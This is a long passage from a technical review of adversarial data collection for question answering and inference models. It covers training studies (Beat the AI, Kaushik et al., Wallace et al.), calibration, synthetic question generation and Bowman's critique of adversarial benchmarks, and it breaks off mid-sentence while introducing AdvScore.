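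All three groups worked on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, and those who wrote against a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions from 741 workers.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For each passage, they kept all the questions that had fooled BERT. They drew the same number at random from all the questions the adversarial writers had written about that passage, successful or not, and the same number again from the standard writers' questions. Each set had about 11,300 questions. They also tried adding each set to the 23,100 questions, a variant of Natural Questions, that they had used to train the models in the loop.

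The next table shows RoBERTa's average F1 on two groups of test sets. The adversarial group is the three sets from *Beat the AI*. The broad group is the twelve MRQA sets, of which the researchers describe only DROP as adversarial. The averages are calculated from the published scores for each set.

| Training questions for RoBERTa | Three adversarial tests | Twelve MRQA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 37.5 | 59.1 |
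| Standard | 36.8 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, whether or not they fooled BERT | 46.2 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Existing + standard | 42.2 | 61.4 |
| Existing + adversarial, any outcome | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Existing + adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Training on adversarial data raised scores on the adversarial tests by about nine points. Workers did not choose their group, and a different team wrote the tests, so this is stronger evidence than *Beat the AI* could give that the questions themselves make the difference. On the broad tests, RoBERTa scored 6.5 points lower when trained on the questions that fooled BERT than when trained on standard data. Standard data gave better results on every one of the twelve sets except DROP.

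The gains on adversarial tests also depended on the model. BERT trained on the questions that had fooled BERT scored 21.0 on the test written against RoBERTa and 24.7 on the test written against BERT, compared with 20.4 and 24.6 when trained on standard data. On the test written against BiDAF it did worse, scoring 39.1 compared with 43.8 with standard data.

Training RoBERTa on only the adversarial questions that fooled a model, rather than on all of them, made it worse on the broad tests and no better on the adversarial ones. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of trying to fool a model matters more than success. One likely reason is that workers stop asking the kinds of questions the model answers well. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Training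 on the successful questions gives a model few examples about dates, which are common in ordinary tests. The successful questions should also be faulty more often than the full set of attempts, for the reason given in the previous section, and the researchers had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions.

About 27% of the questions written against BERT counted as successes. At the study's rates, a collector pays about $0.19 per question when keeping all of them and about $0.70, before fees and checking, when keeping only the successes. For most purposes, the successes alone also train a worse model than the full set.

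### Why the verdict was less favourable than in *Beat the AI*

The SQuAD results in *Beat the AI*, by Bartolo and colleagues, and in the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues are closer than the papers' summaries suggest. Adversarial training lowered RoBERTa's score by 2.8 to 10.7 points in *Beat the AI*, and training on questions that fooled BERT lowered it by 4.6 points in the randomised study. Bartolo and colleagues report strong generalisation to ordinary questions because a model trained on hard questions could still answer easy ones. Kaushik and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on the same amount of standard data, and saw no clear benefit outside adversarial tests.

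The range of tests also matters. *Beat the AI* used two ordinary tests, SQuAD and Natural Questions. In the randomised study, RoBERTa's largest drops were on sets that *Beat the AI* did not use: 12.4 points on TriviaQA, 12.1 on DuoRC and 11.5 on SearchQA.

Results on Natural Questions conflict. The questions written against BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score there by 4.1 points in *Beat the AI*, while the questions that fooled BERT lowered it by 5.1 in the randomised study. The strength of the model in the loop partly explains the difference. Bartolo and colleagues expected the method to help most where models already do as well as people on the standard questions, so that annotators have to search for real weaknesses. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 80.5 on its own validation questions but 49.1 on the standard questions that the study's workers wrote. Fooling it took no special insight, so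 the questions that did so would often have been ordinary ones that a better-trained model could answer.

The randomised study deserves more weight on whether the model in the loop causes the difference, because random assignment can establish cause. *Beat the AI* is more informative about loops with strong models, which the randomised study did not really have.

### What Track 2's scoring would have rewarded

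The randomised study also contains the closest published approximation to Track 2, where teams submitted 10,000 examples to train ELECTRA-Large and the organisers tested it on adversarial questions. Kaushik and colleagues trained ELECTRA-Large on sets of 11,300 examples. Its average score on the three adversarial tests was 34.1 with standard data, 33.2 with only questions that had fooled BERT, and 37.0 with adversarial questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT. A team that submitted only questions that had fooled a model might therefore have done no better on average than one that submitted standard data, even on adversarial questions.

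Track 2's scoring rule could have hidden this. When ELECTRA was trained on the successful questions, its scores had a standard deviation across runs of 5.6 to 11.0 points, against 0.7 to 1.6 for standard data. The rule in effect takes the second-highest of five runs, which raises a result by about half a standard deviation on average. With that adjustment, the successful questions score roughly 37 and the standard ones roughly 35, which reverses their order. Adversarial questions included whether or not they fooled the model still score higher than both, at about 38.

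This calculation is rough, and the questions had fooled BERT rather than the model that Track 1 entrants faced. Still, it suggests that a sensible entry would have included the failed attempts.

### Mixing in standard data

Hardly anyone would train a real system on adversarial questions alone, so results from combining them with ordinary questions matter more in practice. When Bartolo and colleagues added any one of three collections of 10,000 adversarial questions to all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, RoBERTa's score on SQuAD no longer fell. It was between 86.5 and 86.7, compared with 86.3 after training on SQuAD alone. On questions written against RoBERTa, its score rose from 26.7 to 45.9 when the added questions had also been written against RoBERTa, and to 52.7 when all three collections were added.

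Adding ordinary questions to the training data also changed which adversarial collection was best. RoBERTa usually scored higher when trained only on the questions written against BiDAF than when trained only on those written against RoBERTa. Once ordinary questions were mixed in, the questions written against RoBERTa gave the highest score on all three adversarial tests. Bartolo and colleagues suggest this may be because a model that sees only the hardest questions overfits to their peculiarities, and a large number of ordinary questions corrects this.

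The disappearance of the loss on SQuAD is limited evidence, since about nine-tenths of the mixture was SQuAD. Testing on data from other sources is harder. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* compares RoBERTa trained on SQuAD with RoBERTa trained on SQuAD plus all 30,000 *Beat the AI* training questions. Average F1 on six of the MRQA sets rose from 60.9 to 64.2. Half of that gain came from Natural Questions, where F1 rose from 58.5 to 68.7.

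In the randomised study, adding questions that had fooled BERT to the existing 23,100 questions lowered the MRQA average from 59.1 to 55.8. The different starting data may explain much of this. Those 23,100 questions were already a variant of Natural Questions, so adversarial data could not repair that weakness. The *Beat the AI* workers had also passed a training stage, and the researchers regularly reviewed samples of their work, which probably left fewer bad questions in that dataset.

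A second reason for the different impressions is that the studies compare adversarial data with different baselines. Adding 30,000 adversarial questions to SQuAD gives a model more training data, so some improvement over SQuAD alone is to be expected. Kaushik and colleagues added the same amount of standard data instead, and it helped more on the broad tests. But their mixture with adversarial questions, included whether or not they fooled the model, scored only 1.1 points lower than the standard mixture on those tests and 7.5 points higher on the adversarial tests. That is a good trade-off for a system that will face hard or hostile questions.

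### Confidence on ambiguous inputs

F1 and accuracy measure whether a model is right and ignore how sure it was. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A model should be right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies. This matters when software passes uncertain cases to a person, because an overconfident model will not pass them on.

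In the workshop's best paper, *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, Li and Michael (2022) found that natural language inference models trained only on adversarial data were overconfident, especially on ambiguous inputs. Adding standard data to the training set reduced the overconfidence.

The way people collect adversarial data suggests how this can happen. Suppose that 60% of careful readers think a statement follows from a passage and 40% think it does not. If a model trains on many such cases with the labels that readers gave, and assigns probability q to "follows", its average loss is

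$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Standard data therefore encourages the model to be as unsure as people are.

Now suppose the model in the loop answers "follows". Only writers who chose the other label have fooled it, so every example of this kind that enters the data carries the minority label. *Adversarial NLI* requires two of three checkers to confirm the label, and such an example would pass that check about 35% of the time. A model trained on the surviving examples sees only the minority label, so it minimizes its loss by being certain of an answer that most readers reject. A stricter filter could remove the ambiguous examples, but then the model would never learn that some questions have no settled answer.

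An accuracy score may not show overconfidence. On the 60/40 cases, a model that gives "follows" a 95% probability and one that gives it 60% choose the same label and are right equally often, but their average losses are 1.23 and 0.67, respectively.

Li and Michael later added a correction beside their published code. The paper had not mentioned that their comparison model, trained on standard data, had seen FEVER-NLI, a set derived from fact-checking, as well as the inference sets SNLI and MNLI. The model had therefore seen all the standard data used to train the starting models for *Adversarial NLI*. Its accuracy on that dataset's test questions is an unfair measure, because writers selected those questions to defeat models with the same training. Calibration on inputs from other sources is a better basis for comparison.

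Calibration is another reason for mixing, independent of the F1 results. A team that judged its mixture only by F1 would not notice the damage to calibration.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

In *Beat the AI* and the randomised study, the models in the loop stayed the same throughout collection. The method's advocates expected repeated rounds to work better, because people would have to find new weaknesses each time the model was retrained. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, whereas earlier work had used one to three.

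To make that affordable they shrank the task. They chose ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Crowdworkers wrote statements, and the model had to decide whether the paragraph implied each one. The researchers ran three collections in parallel, with separate workers:

- **No model.** Workers wrote statements without seeing any prediction.
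- **Static model.** Workers wrote against a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- **Dynamic model.** Workers started against the same RoBERTa model, and the researchers retrained it after every round on everything collected so far.

Each round added 550 statements to each collection, and at least three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label. For the test, the researchers and five invited specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without using a model. People labelled these correctly 93.2% of the time.

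After four rounds, the model trained on standard data was the most accurate, but its accuracy then levelled off while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the dynamic collection reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the standard model. Its lead over the model trained on the static collection was smaller but also statistically significant. The dynamic collection produced the most accurate model even though, after checking, it was about 10% smaller than the standard one, with 6,911 statements against 7,684.

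The reason may lie in the statements. In round 20, a worker with no model wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker facing the dynamic model wrote, "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires counting, and the model got it wrong. Overall, the dynamic statements were longer, had more complex syntax and repeated one another less.

The dynamically collected statements also contained fewer accidental clues to their labels. A model that saw the statements without the paragraphs guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time in the standard collection and 69.7% in the dynamic one. Without real models to beat, workers apparently run out of new ideas and repeat old ones.

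The advantage also appeared when Wallace and colleagues trained another model, ALBERT, on each collection. ALBERT scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with static and 85.8% with dynamic. It made 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with standard data, a smaller gain than RoBERTa's, but the three collections ranked in the same order.

Dynamic examples cost about twice as much each as standard ones. Wallace and colleagues argue that they are still better value because the gains from more standard data had leveled off. That seems right for these ten paragraphs, although the team collected no standard data beyond round 20 to show what the same money would have bought.

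It is unclear whether the result extends beyond ten paragraphs. By the end, the models had trained on about 700 examples for each test paragraph, whereas the *Beat the AI* training sets have about four questions per passage. Collecting 700 examples for each of SQuAD's 18,891 training passages would take about 13 million examples and cost about $13 million, at the *Adversarial NLI* rate of roughly one dollar per example.

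The experiments showed no wider benefits. Models trained on each of the three collections did about as well as the starting model on MNLI's test of unfamiliar genres and on HANS, which tests whether models treat shared words as proof of implication. Dynamic data did not help on HANS even though it had fewer examples of that shortcut. The starting model had already trained on hundreds of thousands of standard examples, so 7,000 more based on ten paragraphs may have been too few to change its general behavior.

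Wallace and colleagues hoped that their small setting would approximate collecting data over a long period and many passages. It may, but their experiment can show the advantage of many rounds only within a narrow subject.

### Software that imitates adversarial writers

If human-written adversarial questions are valuable but scarce, software might produce more of them. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness* describes a way to do this, and its best version is probably the model that Track 1 entrants faced. The software builds questions in four stages:

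1. **Select passages.** The main version used SQuAD's training passages, and a larger one added other Wikipedia text.
2. **Choose possible answers.** A RoBERTa model estimates, for every span in a passage, the probability that somebody would ask about it.
3. **Write a question for each answer.** The researchers trained BART on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the *Beat the AI* questions, so that it would imitate both styles.
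4. **Filter and relabel.** Six question-answering models attempt each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays. If not, but at least two agree on another answer, that becomes the new label. Otherwise the software discards the question.

The second stage needed a method that allows overlapping answers, since "the Tenth Doctor" and "Doctor" could both be answers to something. For a passage c, the model gives each word i a vector s for its role as the start of an answer and each word j a vector e for its role as the end. The probability that the span from i to j is a plausible answer is

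$$p(a_{ij}\mid c) = \sigma\left(\frac{s_i \cdot e_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where d is the length of the vectors and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each span gets its own probability, so choosing one does not rule out another that overlaps it.

The mix of training sources in the third stage affected the quality of the generated questions. The researchers checked 30 questions by hand for each version of BART. When BART was trained on both SQuAD and adversarial questions, 28 of the 30 were valid, compared with 23 when it was trained on adversarial questions alone. BART often wrote complicated questions that didn't match their answers, much as crowdworkers do when they try too hard to make questions difficult.

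The fourth stage did the most to fix this. RoBERTa trained only on unfiltered generated questions scored 45.4 on the questions written against BERT, and relabelling the generated questions raised this to 57.6. Adding a confidence filter raised it to 58.7. Training on human-written data (SQuAD plus *Beat the AI*) gave 65.3, so the generated questions were an imperfect substitute. Training on the generated questions first and the human-written ones afterwards gave the best results. The last column of the table is the average share of questions with which crowdworkers fooled each model, after an expert had checked them.

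| RoBERTa training data | Written against BiDAF (F1) | Written against BERT (F1) | Written against RoBERTa (F1) | Fooled by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD + *Beat the AI* | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same + generated questions on SQuAD passages | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same + generated questions on other Wikipedia passages | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

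The paper's two headline figures, a gain of 3.7 F1 and a fooling rate of 8.8%, belong to different models. The model trained with extra Wikipedia passages gained 3.7 points on average over the three tests, and crowdworkers fooled it 12.3% of the time. The model they fooled 8.8% of the time gained 3.5 points. The difference in F1 is negligible, but it is odd that the model with more varied training was easier to fool. The crowdworkers wrote about SQuAD passages, which may have favoured the model whose training had concentrated on them. The gap in fooling rates could also be due to chance, since each model faced a limited number of workers.

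The second row is more informative. Training on the 30,000 human-written adversarial questions doubled RoBERTa's score on the questions written against RoBERTa, from 26.4 to 53.1, but live annotators still fooled the model 17.6% of the time, down from 20.7%. Adding the generated questions raised F1 by only about five more points but halved the fooling rate. A model's gain on a fixed adversarial test is therefore a poor guide to how much harder it has become to fool, and a study that reports only such tests could badly overstate or understate robustness.

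The generated questions also improved results on nine of the twelve MRQA sets. This is probably the best use anyone in this period made of human-written adversarial data. A few tens of thousands of human-written questions served as a pattern for several hundred thousand generated ones, and the answers of six models helped fix many of the errors.

### When the data helps

The choice should depend first on the questions the finished system will receive. If they resemble ordinary questions from many sources, the same number of standard questions is the better choice and usually costs less. If people will try to trip the system up, adversarial questions are worth including, and they work best as a minority of a larger, mostly standard set. Keeping the questions that fail to fool the model saves money and does less harm to performance on ordinary questions. Calibration is also worth checking before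 and after adding adversarial data, since F1 doesn't measure it.

Repeated rounds of adversarial data collection helped with ten paragraphs and 700 examples for each, so they suit a narrow subject that a system must handle thoroughly, such as a single set of regulations. If a team can afford only a few rounds, the evidence from Wallace and colleagues favours standard data.

These findings are about models from 2018 to 2020, each fine-tuned for a single task. None of the five studies trained a large generative model on human-written adversarial data. Such a model starts with far more knowledge, so it might gain less from the same questions or lose less of its ordinary ability. *Learning What to Fail On*, from 2026, uses software instead of human writers, so it does not establish what human writers add.

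## Can questions written against one model fairly test others?

The training studies found that questions people wrote against one model can improve a different one. A test, however, should give every model a score that reflects its ability, and an adversarial test consists of questions chosen because one model got them wrong. Nie and colleagues meant *Adversarial NLI* to measure progress "even for as yet undiscovered models and architectures". Bowman argued in his Seattle keynote, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, that no adversarial test can do this.

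### Bowman's argument

Bowman defined his target narrowly, as datasets built entirely from examples on which one specific system fails. He thought them promising as training data, as a way of finding out how a model fails, and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. His abstract for the DADC Workshop also approves of live head-to-head comparisons. He objected only to static test sets for scoring new models, and called the method "unfixably broken" for that purpose. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

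1. A benchmark should measure how well models do a specific task, in a specific variety of language and on specific topics. It has to cover the variation and skills that the task involves, without letting bad models score highly through shortcuts.
2. Existing benchmarks fail at this. Keeping only questions that beat a leading model guarantees low scores, so the new test looks healthy, but making a test harder does not make it more representative.
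3. The model in the loop decides which questions get in. The mix of phenomena in the test therefore follows that model's weaknesses and not the task.
4. A benchmark should also rank models by ability. The model in the loop scores zero by design, and models similar to it score low, however good they are.
5. The zero says nothing about absolute ability either, because the procedure would work on people. Anyone who makes occasional slips would score zero on a test made of those slips.

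Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, had already described the problems at steps 3 and 4. If the model in the loop handles negation well, few questions about negation will enter the test, and a later model that handles it badly will lose little. Developers also have an incentive to build models that are "different without being better". For example, they could pretrain a new model only on text that the model in the loop had never seen, so that its mistakes would differ.

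Step 4 is nearly true by definition, but the score would be exactly zero only if the same model were tested solely on questions that fooled it. In the shared task's format, even that model would keep some credit, since a wrong answer could still score up to 40% in word-overlap F1. A retrained copy would also make slightly different mistakes.

Step 5 is right about the model in the loop but weaker for other models. A person could score zero on a test made up of their own mistakes, but other people would do well on it, because checkers keep only questions that a competent reader can answer. Other models' scores are therefore still somewhat informative, especially when compared with human scores on the same questions.

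Bowman's practical worry was that people would read these scores as absolute anyway, and conclude that models were worse than they were. In the Dynabench paper, for example, Kiela and colleagues cite the language model GPT-3's nearly random results on *Adversarial NLI* as evidence that models are still far from human performance on the task. The test examples were not selected against GPT-3, so direct selection cannot explain its score. But they were examples that BERT and RoBERTa got wrong, so we cannot tell from GPT-3's results how far it was from people on inference in general.

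### A worked example

Suppose that models A and B each answer 80% of ordinary questions correctly. Annotators then write 100 questions to fool A, and 62 succeed, the same rate the longhorns team achieved before validation. A scores 38% on this test. B's expected score depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as A.

Let r be the share of A's errors that B also makes. Out of 100 ordinary questions, A gets 20 wrong. B gets 20r of those wrong, and must get another 20(1 − r) wrong among the 80 that A answers correctly, since it also makes 20 errors in all. B's error rate on the questions A can answer is therefore (1 − r)/4. If the 62 fooling questions are typical of A's errors and the other 38 are typical of its successes, B's expected score is

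$$S_B = 62(1-r) + 38\left(1-\frac{1-r}{4}\right) = 38 + 52.5\,(1-r)$$

If B's errors are independent of A's, B misses 20% of the questions A misses, the same rate as on any others, so r is 0.2 and B scores 80%. If B misses 90% of the questions A misses, it scores about 43%. B could therefore finish 42 points ahead of A or only 5, depending on how much their errors overlap, even though the two models are equally good on ordinary questions.

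A better model can also score lower than a worse one. The table adds model C, which is much weaker but has independent errors, and model D, an improved relative of A that errs only on questions A also gets wrong.

| Model | Score on ordinary questions | Share of A's errors it also makes | Expected score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | in the loop | 38 |
| B, independent errors | 80 | 20% | 80 |
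| B, largely the same errors | 80 | 90% | 43 |
| C | 60 | 40% | 60 |
| D | 85 | 75% | 54 |

D is the best of the four models but finishes behind C, the worst. This is an extreme case. In practice, people trying to fool A write questions that are harder than usual for every model, so B would score below 80 and C below 60. Different models also tend to share many errors, which narrows the gaps between their scores.

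The shared task had the structure that Bowman objected to. Teams wrote the Track 1 questions in May 2022, and the organisers planned to use them to score models that other teams would produce in June. The two teams that published their results fooled the Dynabench model with 109 of 200 questions by the software's count. If someone had entered that same model in Track 3, it would have got about 45% of the 200 right, and an equally good but unrelated model would probably have done better. If the organisers kept only the questions that had fooled the model, its handicap would have been even larger.

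Track 2 was less exposed, because the organisers trained ELECTRA-Large on every team's data. Any resemblance between ELECTRA and the RoBERTa model in the loop would have affected all the teams about equally. But the model in the loop was trained on SQuAD, the *Beat the AI* questions and machine-generated questions, which were also obvious sources of data for a Track 2 entry. A team that used them might have reproduced the model's weaknesses and lost to a team whose data was more unusual but no better. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be.

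### Changing the adversary

The experiments behind Bowman's claim about rankings come mostly from Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, of which he was a co-author. Paying people to write a new test against each of many models would have cost too much, so they used software to filter existing tests. Two of the four tests, MNLI and SNLI, are about inference, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Their filter, a modified version of an algorithm called AFLite, works in four steps:

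1. Train the adversary on a sample of the task's training data, and use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of the training examples in this form, and have them label the test examples.
3. Remove every test example that more than a set share of the classifiers label correctly.
4. Remove the easiest training examples as well, and repeat until there is little left to remove.

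Phang and colleagues did this with 18 adversaries, from a tiny relative of RoBERTa to the largest DeBERTa models, which were among the strongest of the time. They then separately trained the 18 models again on the full training data and scored each one on every filtered test. The results are averages over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered using the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking changed from one adversary to the next, even when Phang and colleagues excluded each adversary's own result. Rankings were most distorted on the two inference tests.

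Some of the reshuffling in the rankings is noise, because when 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, a handful of questions can move a model several places. Phang and colleagues accept this possibility, which makes the reshuffling weaker evidence of unfairness than it appears. But noise cannot easily explain the adversaries' own ranks. An adversary usually ranked several places lower on the test it had filtered than on the full test, and never higher, whereas random error would have moved some adversaries up.

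The filter also favoured examples that people disagreed about. Five crowdworkers had labelled each example in the inference tests, and they agreed less on the examples that survived stronger adversaries. Some of these are probably mislabelled and others ambiguous, so the rankings depend on the questions with the least reliable answers. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such examples and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

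On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the models that were stronger on the full test still tended to rank higher after filtering, though not in a consistent order. The models had the most room to improve on those tests, scoring between 41.6% and 87.6% before filtering. Adversarial selection therefore seems to distort rankings most when the models' scores are already close, which is also when people most want a harder test.

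Unlike a person, however, a filter can only choose among existing questions. For questions written by people, Phang and colleagues had only two collections, *Adversarial NLI* and *Beat the AI*, and two adversaries from their list of models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. On the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, most models scored near chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. A model that merely found the questions too hard would score near chance, so the lower score suggests that the writers had selected RoBERTa-Large's errors, even though the copy tested was not the one they had tried to fool.

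The *Beat the AI* tests were harder for every model, but only slightly harder for the model they were written against than for others, and the stronger models still did relatively better. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar pattern. After standard training, BERT did worse on questions written against RoBERTa than on those written against BERT, so the greater difficulty of the RoBERTa questions outweighed any extra difficulty BERT had with questions written against it. Phang and colleagues say they cannot draw strong conclusions from so few collections. In the workshop version of the paper, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method, TextFooler, which alters existing examples, and advised researchers to "tread carefully".

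There is good evidence that human-written questions penalize the model in the loop and its close copies, but much weaker evidence that they scramble the ranking of all the other models. Bowman's conclusion is stronger than these experiments alone can support, but his case also rests on the argument about coverage.

### Are unusual questions a fair target?

The longhorns team, Kovatchev and colleagues, replied to Bowman and to Phang and colleagues in their own paper. They grant that their successful questions are unlike ordinary language, in which people mostly talk about relevant things in simple constructions. But people can also produce and understand sentences nobody has used before, so the team considers these questions "a fair target for improving systems". They add that a question can seem odd only because the person asking has the passage in front of them. Someone speaking to an automated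 assistant might well ask where a person was at a certain time, or how a Boeing 737-200 differs from a 737-200C.

The last point is a good one, and it also applies to SQuAD, whose questions came from people looking at the answer. But the longhorns' actual question about the aircraft was stranger than the one they defend. They asked what feature one would expect in a hypothetical 737-300C, "based on the naming convention for the -200". The model answered with automatic wheel brakes, but the passage explains that the C stands for cargo and means the aircraft can be converted between passenger and cargo use. A reader can work this out, so the question is fair to ask, though few users would ever ask it.

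A test may be unfair even if every question in it is fair. Kovatchev and colleagues report that the model did impressively well on most of the types of question they tried, and that only a small subset of their attacks consistently fooled it more than half the time. They drew their official entry from that subset. This was the right way to win Track 1, but it left most of what the model could do out of the future test. Another model with different weaknesses, for instance in handling negation or mental states, which the longhorns had listed but not chosen, would have lost few points for them. Bowman and Dahl raise the related concern that any test written by experts leans towards phenomena that researchers already study.

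The reply is convincing when the questions are used for training or for finding failures, which is mostly how the longhorns team presented it, but it does not justify a test made only of questions written against one model.

Perhaps one could keep the hard questions and correct for there being too many of them. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, worked out when this is possible. They write a system's overall score as a weighted sum of its scores at each level of difficulty h:

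$$R = \sum_h p(h)\,R_h$$

Here p(h) is the share of questions at difficulty h. Suppose a model scores 95% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. If 80% of ordinary questions are easy, the model scores 80% on an ordinary test but only about 49% on a test in which 62% of the questions are hard. We can recover the 80% if we know the two scores and the shares of easy and hard questions in an ordinary test.

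Reweighting works only if the hard questions are a fair sample of the hard questions that occur naturally. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues met this condition by building their adversarial sets from the hardest images in the original pool of three image-recognition datasets. They note that the original performance can no longer be recovered when people construct or select the hard cases in a special way. Annotators who write questions against a model do this, so reweighting could not have turned the Track 1 questions into an estimate of ordinary performance.

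### Several models in the loop

Kiela and colleagues anticipated the objection that data would depend too much on one model. They proposed putting several models with different architectures in the loop, and they used two for the fourth round of natural language inference on Dynabench.

The worked example gives an idea of how much this helps. Suppose annotators write equal shares of the test against k models, all of which answer 80% of ordinary questions and have independent errors. Each model scores 38 on its own share and 80 on the rest, so its overall score is

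$$80 - \frac{42}{k}$$

The handicap is 42 points with one model in the loop, 21 with two and about 8 with five. When several models are in the loop, they share the handicap equally, so the test can compare them fairly with each other. A new model with independent errors still scores 80 and beats them all. If annotators instead have to fool every model at once, the test concentrates on errors that the models share, and a new model that happens to avoid those errors gets an even bigger advantage.

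Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that the method cannot account for models that are not yet in the loop ("Obviously, we can't"). They thought a varied group of good models was a reasonable approximation, and noted that *Adversarial NLI* had not produced dramatically different results for different models. Phang and colleagues also thought that using several adversaries might reduce the penalty and make the rankings more stable, but they expected the bias towards contested examples to remain, since it appeared with every adversary they tried.

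*AutoCodeBench* (2025), a set of programming problems built with the help of models, offers some evidence on how large the bias is in practice. It used a small DeepSeek model to filter out easy problems, which hurt a Qwen model of modest size more than it hurt DeepSeek's own larger models. The filter seems to have hurt models more for being weak than for being related to it. The other stages also used DeepSeek models, and the paper concludes that the whole process probably favoured the DeepSeek family slightly.

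*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which builds safety tests with several models, reports no significant bias towards the model families it used. When the researchers rebuilt the test in other ways, its rankings of ten models barely changed, with Kendall correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, meaning that one to four of the 45 pairs of models swapped places. These results are reassuring about tests built with a group of models, though software rather than human writers produced the questions in both cases.

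A proper check needs models from outside the process. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compares 15 models from the five families that filtered its questions with three general-purpose models from other families. It also examines whether the exact versions used in filtering score differently from other models in the same families. Three outside models are few, but a similar comparison would have been easy to add to the shared task.

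### Fresh rounds instead of a fixed set

Dynabench's main answer to the problem of static tests was to add new rounds of questions, which annotators would write against each new leading model. Researchers would get used to scores that cannot be compared from year to year, as they already had in machine translation, where the annual contest changes its test. To guard against models forgetting old skills, Kiela and colleagues recommended scoring every model on all the rounds so far and on good static tests, perhaps with less weight on older rounds.

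This concedes part of Bowman's point by accepting that no single adversarial set will last. But each round is still a fixed test for later models. Each is also written against the leading model of the time, which puts that model at a disadvantage compared with newcomers.

Adding standard data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. According to *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes Dynabench's scoring system, the question-answering ranking combined SQuAD with the *Beat the AI* questions. With equal weights, model A in the worked example would average 59, and model B, whose errors are independent of A's, would average 80. This halves the gap, but the remaining difference is still entirely due to how the questions were selected.

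Repeated rounds of data collection may not keep producing progress. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that when researchers alternate between collecting data and fitting a model, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. Another design guarantees more progress but is significantly more complex. Wallace and colleagues saw improvement over 20 rounds, though on only ten paragraphs. Their result is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that progress can stall.

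Fresh questions are most useful when every model has its own attackers. Bowman and Dahl suggest periodic competitions that compare how hard it is to collect valid adversarial examples against each of several systems. Each model would then face people trying to fool it, and none would have to answer questions aimed at another. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues ran nearly this experiment in 2021, when crowdworkers attacked four versions of their model. The fooling rates compare those four models more fairly than any fixed adversarial test would.

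The drawback is that the comparison covers only the models in the experiment. Adding a fifth model a year later means hiring new writers, who may be better or worse at the task than the first group. The organisers could have run Track 3 this way, with entrants submitting models before the writers started, but they would have had to recruit more writers or collect fewer questions for each model.

Bowman proposed collecting hard tests slowly. Researchers would decide which phenomena matter, hire careful workers to write a representative sample, and check it thoroughly. Adversarial collection would help them find phenomena worth including. He thought this slower method was practical because pretrained models no longer need a large training set to go with each test. He also considered small test sets safer than before, because tuning a model's training settings now matters much less.

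Small tests, however, are poor at distinguishing between very good models. Bowman and Dahl point out that improving from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as improving from 80% to 81%, but takes far more questions to detect. They say it takes about 100 times as many, while the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about twelve times as many. Either way, a representative test full of questions that every model can answer needs to be very large to tell good models apart, which is why people turned to adversarial selection.

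Tests written without a model in the loop do not always rank models reliably either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) screened 56 benchmarks and dropped eight because their rankings were unreliable. On four of these, scores were too close to the maximum to separate the models. The other four failed a comparison with published results, a check meant to catch benchmarks that reward following the answer format more than ability.

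### Scoring a test against people

A low score on an adversarial test may mean little by itself, but human scores on the same questions can help to interpret it. *Trick Me If You Can* compared humans and models in live matches. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* turns the comparison into a number called AdvScore, which can be recalculated as models improve.

The researchers fit the item response model from Sung and colleagues' writing competition to answers from people and from ten language models. For each question j they then take the more skilled half, roughly, of the people and of the models, and calculate the margin:

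$$\mu_j = P(\text{skilled people answer correctly}) - P(\text{skilled models answer correctly})$$

The score of a question is

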